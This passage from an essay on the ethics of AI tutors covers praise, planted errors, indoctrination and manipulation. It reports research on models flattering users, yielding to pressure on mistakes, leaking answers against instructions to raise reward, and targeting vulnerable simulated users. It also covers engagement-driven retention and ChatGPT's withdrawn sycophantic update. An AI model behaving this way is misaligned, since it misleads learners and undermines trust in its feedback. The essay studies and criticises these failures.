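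Older learners can also recognise when praise is undeserved. Wulf-Uwe Meyer's experiments, which he reviewed in 1992, found that people who hear a teacher praise someone for succeeding at an easy task often infer that the teacher thinks that person has little ability. If Lena's tutor writes "Amazing!" because she knows that 2 times 3 is 6, she may reasonably wonder whether it rates her ability as low.

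### High standards and an assurance

A tutor can encourage a learner without pretending that weak work is good. David Yeager and colleagues (2014) tested this with 44 seventh graders who had written essays about a personal hero. Their teachers criticized the drafts as usual, and each essay came back with a handwritten note from the teacher. Half the notes said the teacher was giving the comments because of "very high expectations" and knew the student could meet them. The other half said only that the comments were feedback. Among Black students, 17% of those who got the plain note chose to revise their essays, compared with about 70% of those who got the high-expectations note. Among white students, the shares were 62% and 87%, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. In a second experiment, all the students had to revise, and those who had received the high-expectations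 note wrote better final drafts.

Yeager and colleagues attribute the note's effect to trust. A student who suspects that her teacher is biased can't tell whether criticism reflects her essay or the teacher's opinion of people like her, and the note removes some of that doubt. Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross found a similar pattern among university students in 1999. Later studies have mostly been small, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

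This method, usually presented as the honest alternative to inflated praise, is honest only if the teacher has grounds for the assurance. In the experiment, researchers attached the notes at random and the teachers didn't know who got which, so the results show what the assurance did but not whether it has to be true to work. A teacher who has seen a whole class improve can sincerely assure any student in it. An AI tutor that attaches the same sentence to every correction, without checking whether the learner is close to the standard, is saying "I'm sure" without grounds. These experiments also don't show whether a student would trust such a note from a program.

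### Flattery by AI models

Chatbots tend to flatter people, partly because companies train them on users' approval. Their feedback on student work provides some evidence of this tendency. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared instructors' comments on 3,041 answers from computer science students in Spain with comments by three inexpensive models. On answers that instructors had marked 0 to 2 out of 10, the models included praise in 47% to 57% of their comments, while instructors did so in 23%. Instructors pointed out a misunderstanding in 31% of their comments on these answers, compared with 5% to 7% for the models. The models mostly told students what they had left out.

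These figures come from searching the comments for phrases such as "you cover" and "incorrect," so some of the "praise" may only have told students which part was right. The models were also grading, not tutoring. Still, a student who has an idea backward won't find that out from a comment saying she covered the topic well but should add detail. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback it examined, from every model.

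Praise isn't flattery if the learner has earned it, and how much she has earned depends partly on who she is. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, build this into a measure:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The more a contribution exceeds what one would expect from that person, the more praise it deserves. A five-year-old who gets a simple sum right has earned a "Great job!" that an engineer wouldn't earn for the same sum. Likewise, Lena deserves more praise for her first correct factorization than for her twentieth.

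By this measure, 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 15% of GPT-5.4's contained excessive praise, while two other models were at about 30%. The subject made a much bigger difference than the model. Claude praised excessively in 0.3% of replies on chemistry and 42% on moral reasoning, and GPT-5.4 reached 54% on moral reasoning. The cutoff for excessive praise is partly a matter of taste. Two veteran schoolteachers who judged the same replies agreed only moderately with each other, and less with the researchers. But the gap between subjects is too large for taste to explain. It suggests that models overpraise most when no answer key could show the praise to be wrong.

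A tutor can also flatter a learner by giving way when she defends a mistake. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would keep correcting a simulated student under pressure. It used 360 misconceptions in six subjects, written with a language model's help. The student cited class notes, begged the tutor not to say she was wrong, or defended the mistake with advanced jargon that didn't apply. The tutor endorsed the mistake or blurred the correction in about 14% of 4,529 replies. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to pleading (18%) and Claude to jargon (18%).

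It is hard to tell tact from giving in to a student, even for the models that did the first round of judging. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, while Claude flagged 14% of them. When the two judges disagreed, Kasneci and Kasneci made the final decision and nearly always sided with the stricter one. The dialogues were artificial, both companies have since released newer models, and nobody measured what real students would have come to believe. But *Check My Work?* (2025) found that a small model's accuracy rose or fell by as much as 15% depending on whether the student had mentioned a right or a wrong answer. If that carries over to tutors, students who already know the material get better help than those who don't.

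Flattery may affect Lena even if she recognises it. In 1997, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass found that people who knew a computer's praise was unrelated to their work still felt better about themselves and about the computer.

### Feigned ignorance

Teachers have pretended not to know things since Socrates. The pretence gives the learner a reason to explain, and explaining shows her what she hasn't understood. If Lena thinks the tutor already knows how to factor, she may wonder why she needs to explain it.

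Research on *teachable agents*, computer characters that learners instruct, suggests that the tutor needn't fool the learner. In Betty's Brain, developed at Vanderbilt University, students teach a character called Betty by drawing a map of causes and effects. Betty answers questions by following the map, so her answers repeat any errors in it. Catherine Chase and colleagues (2009) gave eighth graders the same software but told some that the character was a pupil they were teaching and others that it represented them. Those who were told they were teaching presumably knew that their pupil was a program, but they still spent more time studying and learned more than the others. The weaker students benefited most.

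Betty knows only what is on the map, but a large language model can solve the problem, so its ignorance is an act. Hyoungwook Jin and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that programming students could teach, and had to restrict what it could draw on so that it wouldn't show knowledge a beginner lacks. The tutor doesn't deceive Lena if it tells her it is playing a part. But saying "I don't know this one either" is a lie, and she may discover it as soon as she asks something harder. She would then have reason to doubt the tutor's next "I don't know," which might be true and important.

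Inon describes a more elaborate pretence, in which a teacher asks a restless child to water the school's plastic plants every day with a heavy bucket and tells him they will die if he forgets. Inon thinks this may be appropriate, since the child uses up some energy, perhaps learns responsibility, and isn't misled about anything that matters to him. This seems too generous. The child thinks he is keeping something alive, and if he ever touches a leaf he will find out that his teacher invented the responsibility she praised him for, when she could have arranged real plants almost as easily.

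### Planted errors

Looking for mistakes can be good practice. Bruce McLaren and colleagues (2015) had 390 middle school students either solve decimal problems or find, explain and fix errors that fictional students had made. The two groups scored about the same right afterward, but the error group did better a week later. Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) found that seeing incorrect solutions helped learners who already knew a lot, while those who knew little did better with only correct ones.

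McLaren's students knew they were looking at mistakes, so the benefit didn't depend on deception. Hiding the error also gives learners practice at checking an answer that looks authoritative, which is useful because chatbots make mistakes. But a learner who isn't expecting an error may learn it. If Lena accepts (x − 1)(x − 6) and then closes the app, the tutor has taught her something false.

Planted errors also make an AI tutor harder to trust. Pupils know a human teacher well enough to judge whether she means it when she says "I wondered who would spot that." Lena can't tell a chatbot's planted errors from its real ones, so it can pass off any mistake as a test. A general warning in advance makes the exercise fair, but to keep it honest, the tutor also has to record each planted error before showing it and correct it before the session ends.

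### Simplifications

In Inon's triangle example, a teacher who researches non-Euclidean geometry tells her class that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Inon counts this as deception but sees nothing wrong with it, because the pupils need to learn the simple version first. Little in their lives depends on the belief, so they will give it up easily later.

This is right about most simplifications, but some are harder to unlearn than he suggests. Karen Karp, Sarah Bush and Barbara Dougherty (2014) list 13 "rules that expire" in elementary mathematics. One is that multiplying makes a number bigger, which pupils still believe when they meet fractions. A few extra words avoid the problem. "On a flat surface, a triangle's angles add up to 180°" is true and no harder to learn. Lena's tutor can say that x² = −1 has no solution "among the numbers you've met so far." When she reaches complex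 numbers, she will find that the tutor told her the truth.

Simplifications about the learner's own life need more care. Inon cites the writer Jonathan Kozol's description of poor American children reciting "I have confidence that I can learn" 30 times each morning. Their school tells them that their success depends on them, but doesn't mention the obstacles they face. This belief affects whom the children will blame if they fail, whereas a belief about the sum of a triangle's angles does not.

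### Questions with a fixed end

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy guesses wrong twice. Socrates then introduces the diagonal himself, and the boy agrees step by step that a square built on it has the right area. Socrates' questions are fair, but his repeated claim that he is only asking questions is hard to accept.

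On one view, pupils in a facilitated class discussion follow a plan as much as pupils at a lecture do, but are less likely to notice. In a *community of inquiry*, pupils read a story, raise their own questions about it and reason together while a teacher facilitates. The teacher may sincerely believe that she imposes nothing. But the author wrote the story to exercise a kind of reasoning that children supposedly lack, the teacher requires pupils to ask about it, and the exercises that follow check whether they have learned the intended way of thinking.

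The charge is fair for some lessons, but it is weaker against a teacher who changes course because of what pupils say, since she can't have fixed the conclusion in advance. So it matters whether a learner's answer could change where the questions lead. When Lena's tutor asks which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to 5, she knows that nothing she says will change the answer, so the question doesn't deceive her. The tutor would deceive her if it asked what she thinks about a political issue and kept asking until she agreed with a view it hadn't disclosed.

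### What indoctrination is

Teaching that leaves a learner unable to question what she has learned may be indoctrination, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so. Some point to the content taught, and others to the teacher's methods, her intentions or the results. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, and Raimondi (2021), in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, survey the main theories, none of which fits every case.

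One theory defines indoctrination by its content, which must be an ideology taught as true. But most people don't call ordinary civics lessons indoctrination, even though they promote democracy, which is part of an ideology. John White argued that a teacher can indoctrinate without any ideology, for instance by fixing in pupils' minds the belief that they aren't very intelligent.

Defining indoctrination by its method, as getting people to believe things without letting them weigh the reasons, faces two objections. The definition seems to count drilling the multiplication table as indoctrination, and it leaves out the clever indoctrinator who supplies arguments for the doctrine and replies to every likely objection.

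Ivan Snook held that a teacher indoctrinates if she intends pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. Brian Crittenden objected that a teacher who sincerely but wrongly thinks she has good evidence can indoctrinate too. Snook's theory is also awkward to apply to a program, which may have no intentions.

**Outcome.** Ranalli himself favors identifying indoctrination by its result. In *Closed minded belief and indoctrination* (2022), people with indoctrinated beliefs also believe that it is wrong to take the alternatives seriously. People can hold liberal democratic beliefs this way as easily as fascist ones. Some closed-mindedness seems harmless, though, such as a child's refusal to consider that the Earth might be flat.

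Raimondi thinks indoctrination is a kind of manipulation, not education gone wrong. On her account, which follows Gideon Yaffe's, the indoctrinator shapes what another person counts as a reason so that they reliably do what he wants, and he steps in whenever they start to drift. This explains why giving indoctrinated people arguments may not free them, but it doesn't cover a sincere teacher who has nothing to gain.

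*The Limits of "Indoctrination" Talk* (Sonia Maria Pavel, Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that the search for a neutral test for indoctrination is misguided. A teacher in Idaho had to take down a sign reading "Everyone is welcome here" because critics thought it partisan. Pavel says no rule about open-mindedness can settle that dispute, since second graders are only beginning to develop the reasoning that such a rule depends on. In her view, people have to argue about what schools should teach. She is right that no procedure can replace that argument, but that doesn't make procedure irrelevant. After deciding to teach that the Earth is round, we could still teach it either by showing children ships disappearing over the horizon or by punishing those who question it.

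### Whether a teacher must be certain

A teacher who asks leading questions is teaching *directively*, which means encouraging pupils to believe something and not just to understand it. *Noncognitive religious influence and initiation* (Wareham, 2024) sets out Tillson's rule for when this is permissible. Teachers should promote a belief if it would be irrational to reject it, and discourage it if it would be irrational to hold it. If a rational person could either accept or reject the belief, teachers should discuss it without taking sides. Tillson puts religious claims in this last group.

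Lewin objects that this demands a certainty nobody has. Although scientists revise their theories and historians reinterpret events, he thinks teachers are right to present the best current hypothesis, often without calling it one. He adds that all education promotes something, even if only patience or eating vegetables. He concludes that a teacher may promote even an uncertain religious belief, provided she intends the child's good and helps the child see that other people live and think differently.

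In *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation*, Tillson replies that he never required certainty, only evidence strong enough to make denial irrational. He now also allows teachers to encourage as much confidence in a claim as the evidence supports, while explaining what would count against it. He rejects Lewin's suggestion that standards of rationality belong to a particular culture, since a teacher from any culture must count correctly to know how many children are on a school trip.

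This reply resolves most of the dispute about certainty, but Tillson and Lewin still disagree about whether a teacher who thinks a belief will do a child good may promote it when reasonable people reject it. For an AI tutor, Tillson's answer seems safer. Lewin relies on an educator who knows where her own outlook comes from and can help a child see past it. A chatbot can easily say that its views have a history, but Lena cannot check whether it describes that history correctly. She also loses little if the chatbot keeps its opinion to itself.

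Wareham points out that feelings and habits influence people too, which neither rule handles easily. A child can come to hold an opinion because it makes her feel that she belongs. Tillson replies that his rule covers attitudes as well as beliefs. Even so, it would be hard to notice that a tutor was always slightly warmer about some answers than others.

### A settled question and a contested one

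Suppose Lena has to write about why the planet has warmed since 1950. She tells her tutor that, according to her notes, the sun caused it, and asks the tutor not to say she is wrong. Any reasonable reading of the evidence points to human activity, so the tutor may lead her to that conclusion, and agreeing with her would be a failure. It might gently say that the sun does influence climate, then ask what satellites have recorded about the sun's output since the late 1970s. The records show no upward trend. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the surface warmed, which a brighter sun wouldn't explain. The tutor should also explain what evidence would have supported her notes, such as a steady rise in sunlight, so that she learns how to judge the claim as well as what to believe.

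The next essay asks whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote. If the tutor asked only questions like "Would you trust everyone in your class to choose a government?", it would be arguing against a lower voting age without admitting it, even though each question sounds open. "Is it fair to tax people who can't vote?" sounds open too, but favours the other side. The tutor should tell Lena that it isn't aiming at either answer and then press her on whichever one she chooses. It should be as direct about the factual parts of the question as it was about the sun. For instance, Austria has let 16-year-olds vote since 2007, and researchers have studied how many do.

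If the high rates of excessive praise for moral reasoning carry over to essays like this one, flattery is a more likely problem here than preaching. A tutor that calls Lena's first thought "nuanced" gives her a reason to stop thinking and leaves her more attached to the opinion she started with. On most of these theories this isn't indoctrination, because the tutor has no doctrine to pass on.

### "I'm sure you can do this" and the planted error

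Lena's tutor shouldn't say "I'm sure you can do this" unless something in her work supports it, as something often does. "You factored x² − 7x + 12 on Tuesday, and this one works the same way" encourages her and gives her a reason she can check. If she has never factored anything, the tutor can say that it doesn't know yet how she will do but will help if she gets stuck. This is less encouraging, but she will be able to believe the tutor when it does say it is sure.

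An AI tutor shouldn't claim not to know the answer. It can ask for the same explanation without lying by saying "Pretend I'm new to this and teach me." It may plant an error such as (x − 1)(x − 6) if Lena knows that it sometimes does this and has learned to check a factorization by multiplying it out, and if it never lets her leave believing the mistake. With a beginner, it should say that one of the lines is wrong and ask her to find it.

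## Steering by a system without intentions, run by a company with interests

The verdicts on Lena's tutor so far rest on the assumption that it chooses each move on purpose, as a human tutor would. Suppose instead that it writes "One more before you go?" whenever she tries to leave, though nobody at the company wrote that line or asked for it. The company tried out several versions of the tutor and released the one that kept pupils practicing longest, which happened to be the one that did this. Lena stays for another quarter of an hour, and it isn't obvious that anyone has manipulated her.

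### Manipulation and intent

Many definitions of manipulation require intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists three components: an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to change it, and deniability. The company had the incentive, but no person intended the parting question. On this definition, the tutor manipulated Lena only if the program has intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether any program does.

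The requirement may be too strict even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marcia Baron, who thinks a manipulator need only aim to get his way and be reckless about how, perhaps without realizing it. In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

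The entry then imagines an algorithm that tries out notifications and page designs and keeps the ones that hold users' attention. It could easily settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers could respond in several ways:

- Manipulation needs no intention, so the algorithm manipulates people.
- Manipulation needs an intention, so it doesn't.
- The algorithm manipulates people only in a looser sense.
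- Manipulation is carelessness about how an influence works, and the algorithm or its designer can show that carelessness.

Dropping the intent requirement without replacing it makes the concept of manipulation too broad. Jessica Pepp and colleagues show this in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk, with the example of Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks and mistakes a streak of mud on the pavement for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her. Pepp and colleagues therefore count a behavior as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. Frightening people isn't why the mud is there, whereas an advertising algorithm shows a user an ad because similar users tend to click on it.

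The tutor's parting question meets the condition because it survived testing by keeping pupils in the app, but so does a good hint that survived by getting pupils to think. The condition therefore has to be combined with an account of what makes an influence bad, such as Barnhill's. Pepp and colleagues think this may be what people *should* mean by "manipulation", though they don't insist that people already do. Their reasons are that we want the concept to pick out sources of repeated bad influence, and that regulators can judge an influence more reliably than a state of mind.

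Sven Nyholm, in the same book, prefers the looser sense. Manipulativeness is a vice, and he thinks no current technology can be responsible for its vices. But a program can treat people in "manipulation-like" ways, and it can belong to a team of humans and machines that manipulates people. A tutoring company fits that description of a team fairly well. Its staff set the goals, watch the results and decide whether to keep the tutor running, while the model writes the sentences.

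Klenk reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the victim. He argues that someone's behavior is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, so Othello would have had the same complaint if Iago had been a cyborg.

The view of manipulation as carelessness seems to fit a trained tutor best. Training and testing keep whatever behavior scores well. If the score the company chose counts only whether Lena stays, the process takes no account of whether she sees any reason to stay. This is the disregard that Klenk describes, without a mind behind it. If manipulation strictly required intent, the company would also have a reason not to find out how its tutor keeps pupils practicing.

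A designer's carelessness doesn't explain every case, because a company might test a tutor thoroughly and still release one that behaves badly in a way nobody foresaw. It still makes sense to call that behavior manipulative. How much to blame the company is a separate question, which depends on what it did to prevent the behavior and how quickly it acted once it knew.

### What the training rewards

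An AI tutor can come to flatter pupils without anyone wanting it to. Suppose, for example, that a company scores each reply on how much the pupil learns from it and how much she likes it.

| Reply | Learning | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Flattery with the answer | 0.02 | 0.90 |

If approval has weight w and learning has weight 1 − w, the hint scores 0.6w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.10 + 0.50w. Flattery scores 0.9w + 0.02(1 − w), or 0.02 + 0.88w. Flattery scores higher when 0.38w > 0.08, or when w is above about 0.21. The company could therefore give learning nearly four times the weight of approval and still train the tutor to flatter.

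This happens because the two replies differ by 0.30 in approval but only 0.08 in learning. If the company multiplied its learning scores by five, the flattering reply would win only when approval's weight was above 0.57. A school therefore learns very little from a promise that "learning counts for 70% of the score" unless the company also explains the scales. Approval is also easier to collect, because Lena can press a thumbs-up button at once, but measuring what she learned requires a later test.

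One remedy is to disqualify some replies instead of weighing them. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains a tutor on the student's measured improvement, and a conversation qualifies only if the tutor said nothing false and didn't hand over the solution. A tutor that flattered the student and gave away the answer would fail at any value of w. *PEARL* (2026) has a model judge tutors on several qualities, including accuracy, not leaking answers and emotional support. The student's approval could affect the score again if the judge scores praise as emotional support.

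Even a reward for the student's success can lead a tutor to give away answers. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a tutor with no penalty for bad teaching got the most student success by leaking answers. It sometimes reduced a problem to a fragment like "2+3=?", even when its instructions forbade this. Raising the penalty reduced both the leaks and the students' success. So the learning score has to measure what Lena can do later without the tutor. Otherwise, the tutor can raise the score by doing her work for her.

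### Models trained on approval

Researchers knew about this problem before it reached the public. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing it within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill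 and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that people who got this version in trials were also more likely to come back daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what people reward. In one dataset, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, drawn from five countries and designed to capture diverse values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreeable replies appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, defended a mistaken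 moral claim, the more agreeable reply led by 23 percentage points.

Companies also use models as graders in training, and the wording of a grader's instructions can affect how the trained model behaves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when its graders emphasized values like supportiveness and empathy than when they downplayed them. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

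Approval training isn't the only source of the habit, either. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 versions of 30 open models from 10 families, saved at different points in training. They wrote a moral verdict into each conversation as if the model had given it, had the user disagree, and measured how often the model switched. Most of the models gave way even before the stage when companies usually train on approval. In one model, disagreement raised the chance of switching by 24 percentage points at first, and by 59 points soon after developers added examples of instructions to its data. Later training made models more likely to switch in some cases and less likely in others, depending on how it was done. A company therefore still has to test its tutor for flattery even if it never uses thumbs-up ratings.

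People can also like a reply that doesn't flatter them. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) compared replies with the same substance and found that people preferred the more receptive ones and thought users would be more likely to listen to them. A tutor that corrects Lena kindly may teach her more than one that corrects her curtly.

Training a model to sound kind can also change the substance of its answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 when the user had stated a belief. It is safer to decide what a correction must contain before adjusting its tone.

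Competition may not solve the problem, because a company that removes flattery from its model could lose customers to one that doesn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that flattery increased users' trust in the models.

### Whose purpose a reminder serves

Suppose Lena gets the message "You haven't factored anything since Tuesday. Ten minutes now?" The same message may come because she is about to forget the method, because the company reports how many people use its app each day, or for both reasons.

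We can tell which purpose the message serves by looking at cases where the purposes conflict. If it is for Lena's benefit, it should stop when her test is over, when she has mastered factoring, or when she tells the tutor that she practiced on paper with a friend. If it keeps coming, most often just before midnight, it probably serves the daily count.

The company's decisions are better evidence of what its reminders are for than the messages themselves. Suppose one reminder brings back 30% of pupils and another 25%, but pupils who get the second do better on a test a month later. Which one the company keeps shows whether its reminders are meant mainly to bring pupils back or to help them learn. An outsider can't see that choice without access to the company's experiments, but the results it pays its staff for are a clue.

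According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), the language-learning company Duolingo set aside $11.4 million in one quarter for a company-wide bonus that depends on growth in daily users, who then numbered 64.9 million. Its chief executive credited a strategy of prioritizing teaching quality and user growth. The two can go together, since people who quit an app learn nothing more from it. But the bonus gives every employee a reason to prefer the reminder that brings back 30%.

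It can also be unclear whether a product's features serve the learner or the company. In his chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Parmer notes that some of Duolingo's features were plausibly meant to keep people using the app. Learners had "crowns" that sometimes broke, and they had to do exercises to repair them. The app also placed people in leagues with leaderboards. There is a good case for the crowns if they break when the learner is likely to have forgotten something, because people need to review vocabulary they forget. It is harder to see how the leagues help anyone learn a language.

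Companies that make general chatbots face similar pressure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In October 2025, after OpenAI released a safer model that some users found cold, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Return visits are a particularly poor measure for a tutor. A pupil may come back because the explanations are clear or because she can no longer start a problem alone, and usage figures don't distinguish between the two. If a tutor removes its scaffolding as Lena improves, she should need it less for quadratics, though she may return for the next topic.

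Recognizing these designs doesn't make people immune to them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots used for emotional support, reports that the chatbots tend to end replies by inviting the user to continue. Participants who recognized the chatbots' flattery still felt drawn in by it.

### Data, patience and scale

A tutor needs to know which steps Lena gets wrong, but the same record can also help it sell to her. If the tutor has learned that she gives up after two failures, it can offer an easier problem after the first, or wait for the second and mention the paid version. Personal details can also make its answers worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the synthetic user. Putting the matching profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, while putting long analytical text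 there instead lowered it slightly. This is a reason for a tutor to keep notes on Lena's algebra but not on her personality or opinions.

Patience is one of the best things about an AI tutor. It can explain factoring for the eleventh time without irritation, so a slow learner needn't feel like a burden. But it can also prompt a learner to do one more problem every night for years, whereas a person would eventually tire of nagging and stop.

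A human tutor's bad habit affects a few dozen pupils, whereas ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit them all. Scale can also hide harm to a minority. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, a few of whom were easy to win over with harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average satisfaction score would not have revealed the harm.

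Scale also has an advantage, because a company can correct a tutor everywhere at once, as OpenAI did in about a day, and an examiner can test it with the same thousand messages that pupils send. But the test results may not apply to the next model. Huang and Cai found that models built from the same base gave way on different questions, even when their average scores were similar. A school that approves a tutor in September may be using a model with different weaknesses by January.

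In the LearnLM trial a person checked each message before a pupil saw it, but teenagers using a chatbot at home usually have nobody checking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the case of Adam Raine, a California teenager who signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April 2025. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This is an extreme case, but it shows how a homework tool can become a confidant without any adult noticing.

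### The Tutoring Test

Perhaps a program shouldn't be a tutor at all. In *AI Can Serve as a Morally Responsible Writing Tutor*, Thompson (2026) argues against the claim in his paper's title with a thought experiment called the Tutoring Test. A student writing an essay about Socrates types her questions into a terminal, which sends them to a human tutor and an AI called Righter in separate rooms. For an hour their replies are identical. Both tutors have read the assignment, which forbids feedback on thesis statements, but when the student asks, both suggest a better thesis.

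Thompson asks whom the instructor would hold responsible. She could talk to the human tutor about what he did or report him, but it would be absurd to bring Righter before a disciplinary board or have it write an essay on how it had damaged trust. Thompson concludes that Righter isn't really a tutor, because good tutoring requires a moral agent who understands the rules and can be held accountable for following them.

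The test shows that Righter can't answer for its conduct, but not that it teaches any worse than the human tutor. Thompson stipulated that their replies were identical, so the student got the same help from both, and the human tutor broke the rule despite being a moral agent.

Thompson could reply that moral agents will behave better over many sessions, because they can be tempted to bend a rule and then decide against it. People could check that prediction by watching what tutors do. Software sometimes follows a rule more reliably than a sympathetic person would. In Pisan's system, ordinary code limits the help a student can get, whatever she types. Thompson says such guardrails give only the appearance of understanding right and wrong. Even if he is right, a guardrail that blocks thesis feedback would still protect the assignment. His point is stronger for cases nobody foresaw, where a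 tutor has to work out what an assignment is for.

Someone else can also be responsible. Thompson himself says the instructor might call Righter's designers. A textbook isn't a moral agent, but its author answers for its mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because nobody chose Righter's reply the way an author chooses each sentence, so a tutoring company has to do more than a publisher. It should accept that "the model came up with it" is no excuse, keep a record of what its tutor tells pupils, and give schools a person to complain to.

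Some of a tutor's help depends on who gives it. When Lena's teacher says he believes in her, he risks being wrong and having to face her. An AI tutor risks nothing by saying the same words. This is a good reason to keep a teacher involved, and for the AI to encourage her by pointing to work she has done. The hint about two numbers doesn't have this problem, because Lena can check where it leads by multiplying out the factors.

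### The extra chat and the sales pitch

After Lena solves her equation, her tutor asks about her weekend, chats with her for ten minutes, and remarks that the paid version could have helped her solve it faster. The company can't defend this by saying that nobody programmed the small talk if it chose this version of the tutor because pupils stayed longer and more of them subscribed. In that case, the small talk is there because it has those effects, and the company didn't care whether Lena had any reason to stay.

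When the work is done, the tutor should say so and stop. It may offer Lena one more problem if she has a test coming and the problem would help, but it should accept a no. If she starts a conversation, a friendly reply is harmless as long as the company doesn't reward the tutor for keeping her talking.

The company needs income to keep the free tutor running. It can advertise the paid version to Lena's parents, who would be paying, outside the lesson and in a notice that is clearly an advertisement. It should not use the tutor's record of where Lena struggles to decide when they see it. The company also must not make the free tutor's hints worse to sell better ones, because Lena couldn't know that the company was partly causing her difficulty with quadratics.

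## What current rules forbid and require of AI tutors

Under official guidance in England, companies should not let an AI tutor keep a learner chatting in order to sell them a subscription. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for AI used in schools and colleges. An update on January 19, 2026 added sections on cognitive development and manipulation, so the standards now require some kinds of steering and forbid others. In her *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Bridget Phillipson summed up the required kind by saying that AI must "encourage, not spoon feed". Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’* that the standards are non-statutory, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

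### Required steering

By default, a product must not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually. It should ask the learner to try a first step or explain what she understands, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". It must also add some friction, or require a teacher's approval, before she can switch from coaching to a mode that gives solutions more freely. Exceptions are allowed in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge.

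Lena's hint easily meets these rules, which resemble the default that the evidence seemed to favor. The rule on worked examples is harder to defend, because beginners may need to see a different equation solved, and the standards treat showing one much like giving away the answer. A tutor could perhaps comply by asking Lena what she knows and showing the example if she says "nothing", but a cautious developer might not risk it.

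Products must also track and report when learners hand their thinking over to the system, for instance by clicking a button to reveal the solution. This helps a teacher notice a pupil who reveals every answer. But a pupil who knows this override is recorded may hesitate to use it, even though she is entitled to.

### Forbidden steering

The department's section on manipulation bans "manipulative or persuasive strategies" and the exploitation of users. It gives examples but doesn't define manipulation. The table compares these examples with the philosophers' accounts; the matches are inferences from those accounts.

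| Forbidden | Closest account | Where the ban goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Trickery or carelessness | Hardly at all, if warm praise that is deserved doesn't count |
| Deceiving or misleading the user | Trickery | Harmless pretense and, read strictly, school simplifications |
| "Absolute, or unjustified confidence" | Trickery or carelessness | Complete confidence that 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Pressure to conform | Pressure | True news about classmates that shows a problem is solvable |
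| Guilt or fear used to motivate | Pressure | Worry that fits the facts |
| Threats of loss, punishment or withheld benefits | Pressure, sometimes coercion | Notice of a consequence that the tutor didn't create |
| Inappropriate promises of reward | Worse reasoning | Honest incentives |
| Prolonging use for engagement or revenue | Carelessness | Extra time that also helps the learner |
| Biased steering toward paid options, ads mixed with teaching, dark patterns | Trickery or carelessness | Clearly labeled ads inside a lesson |

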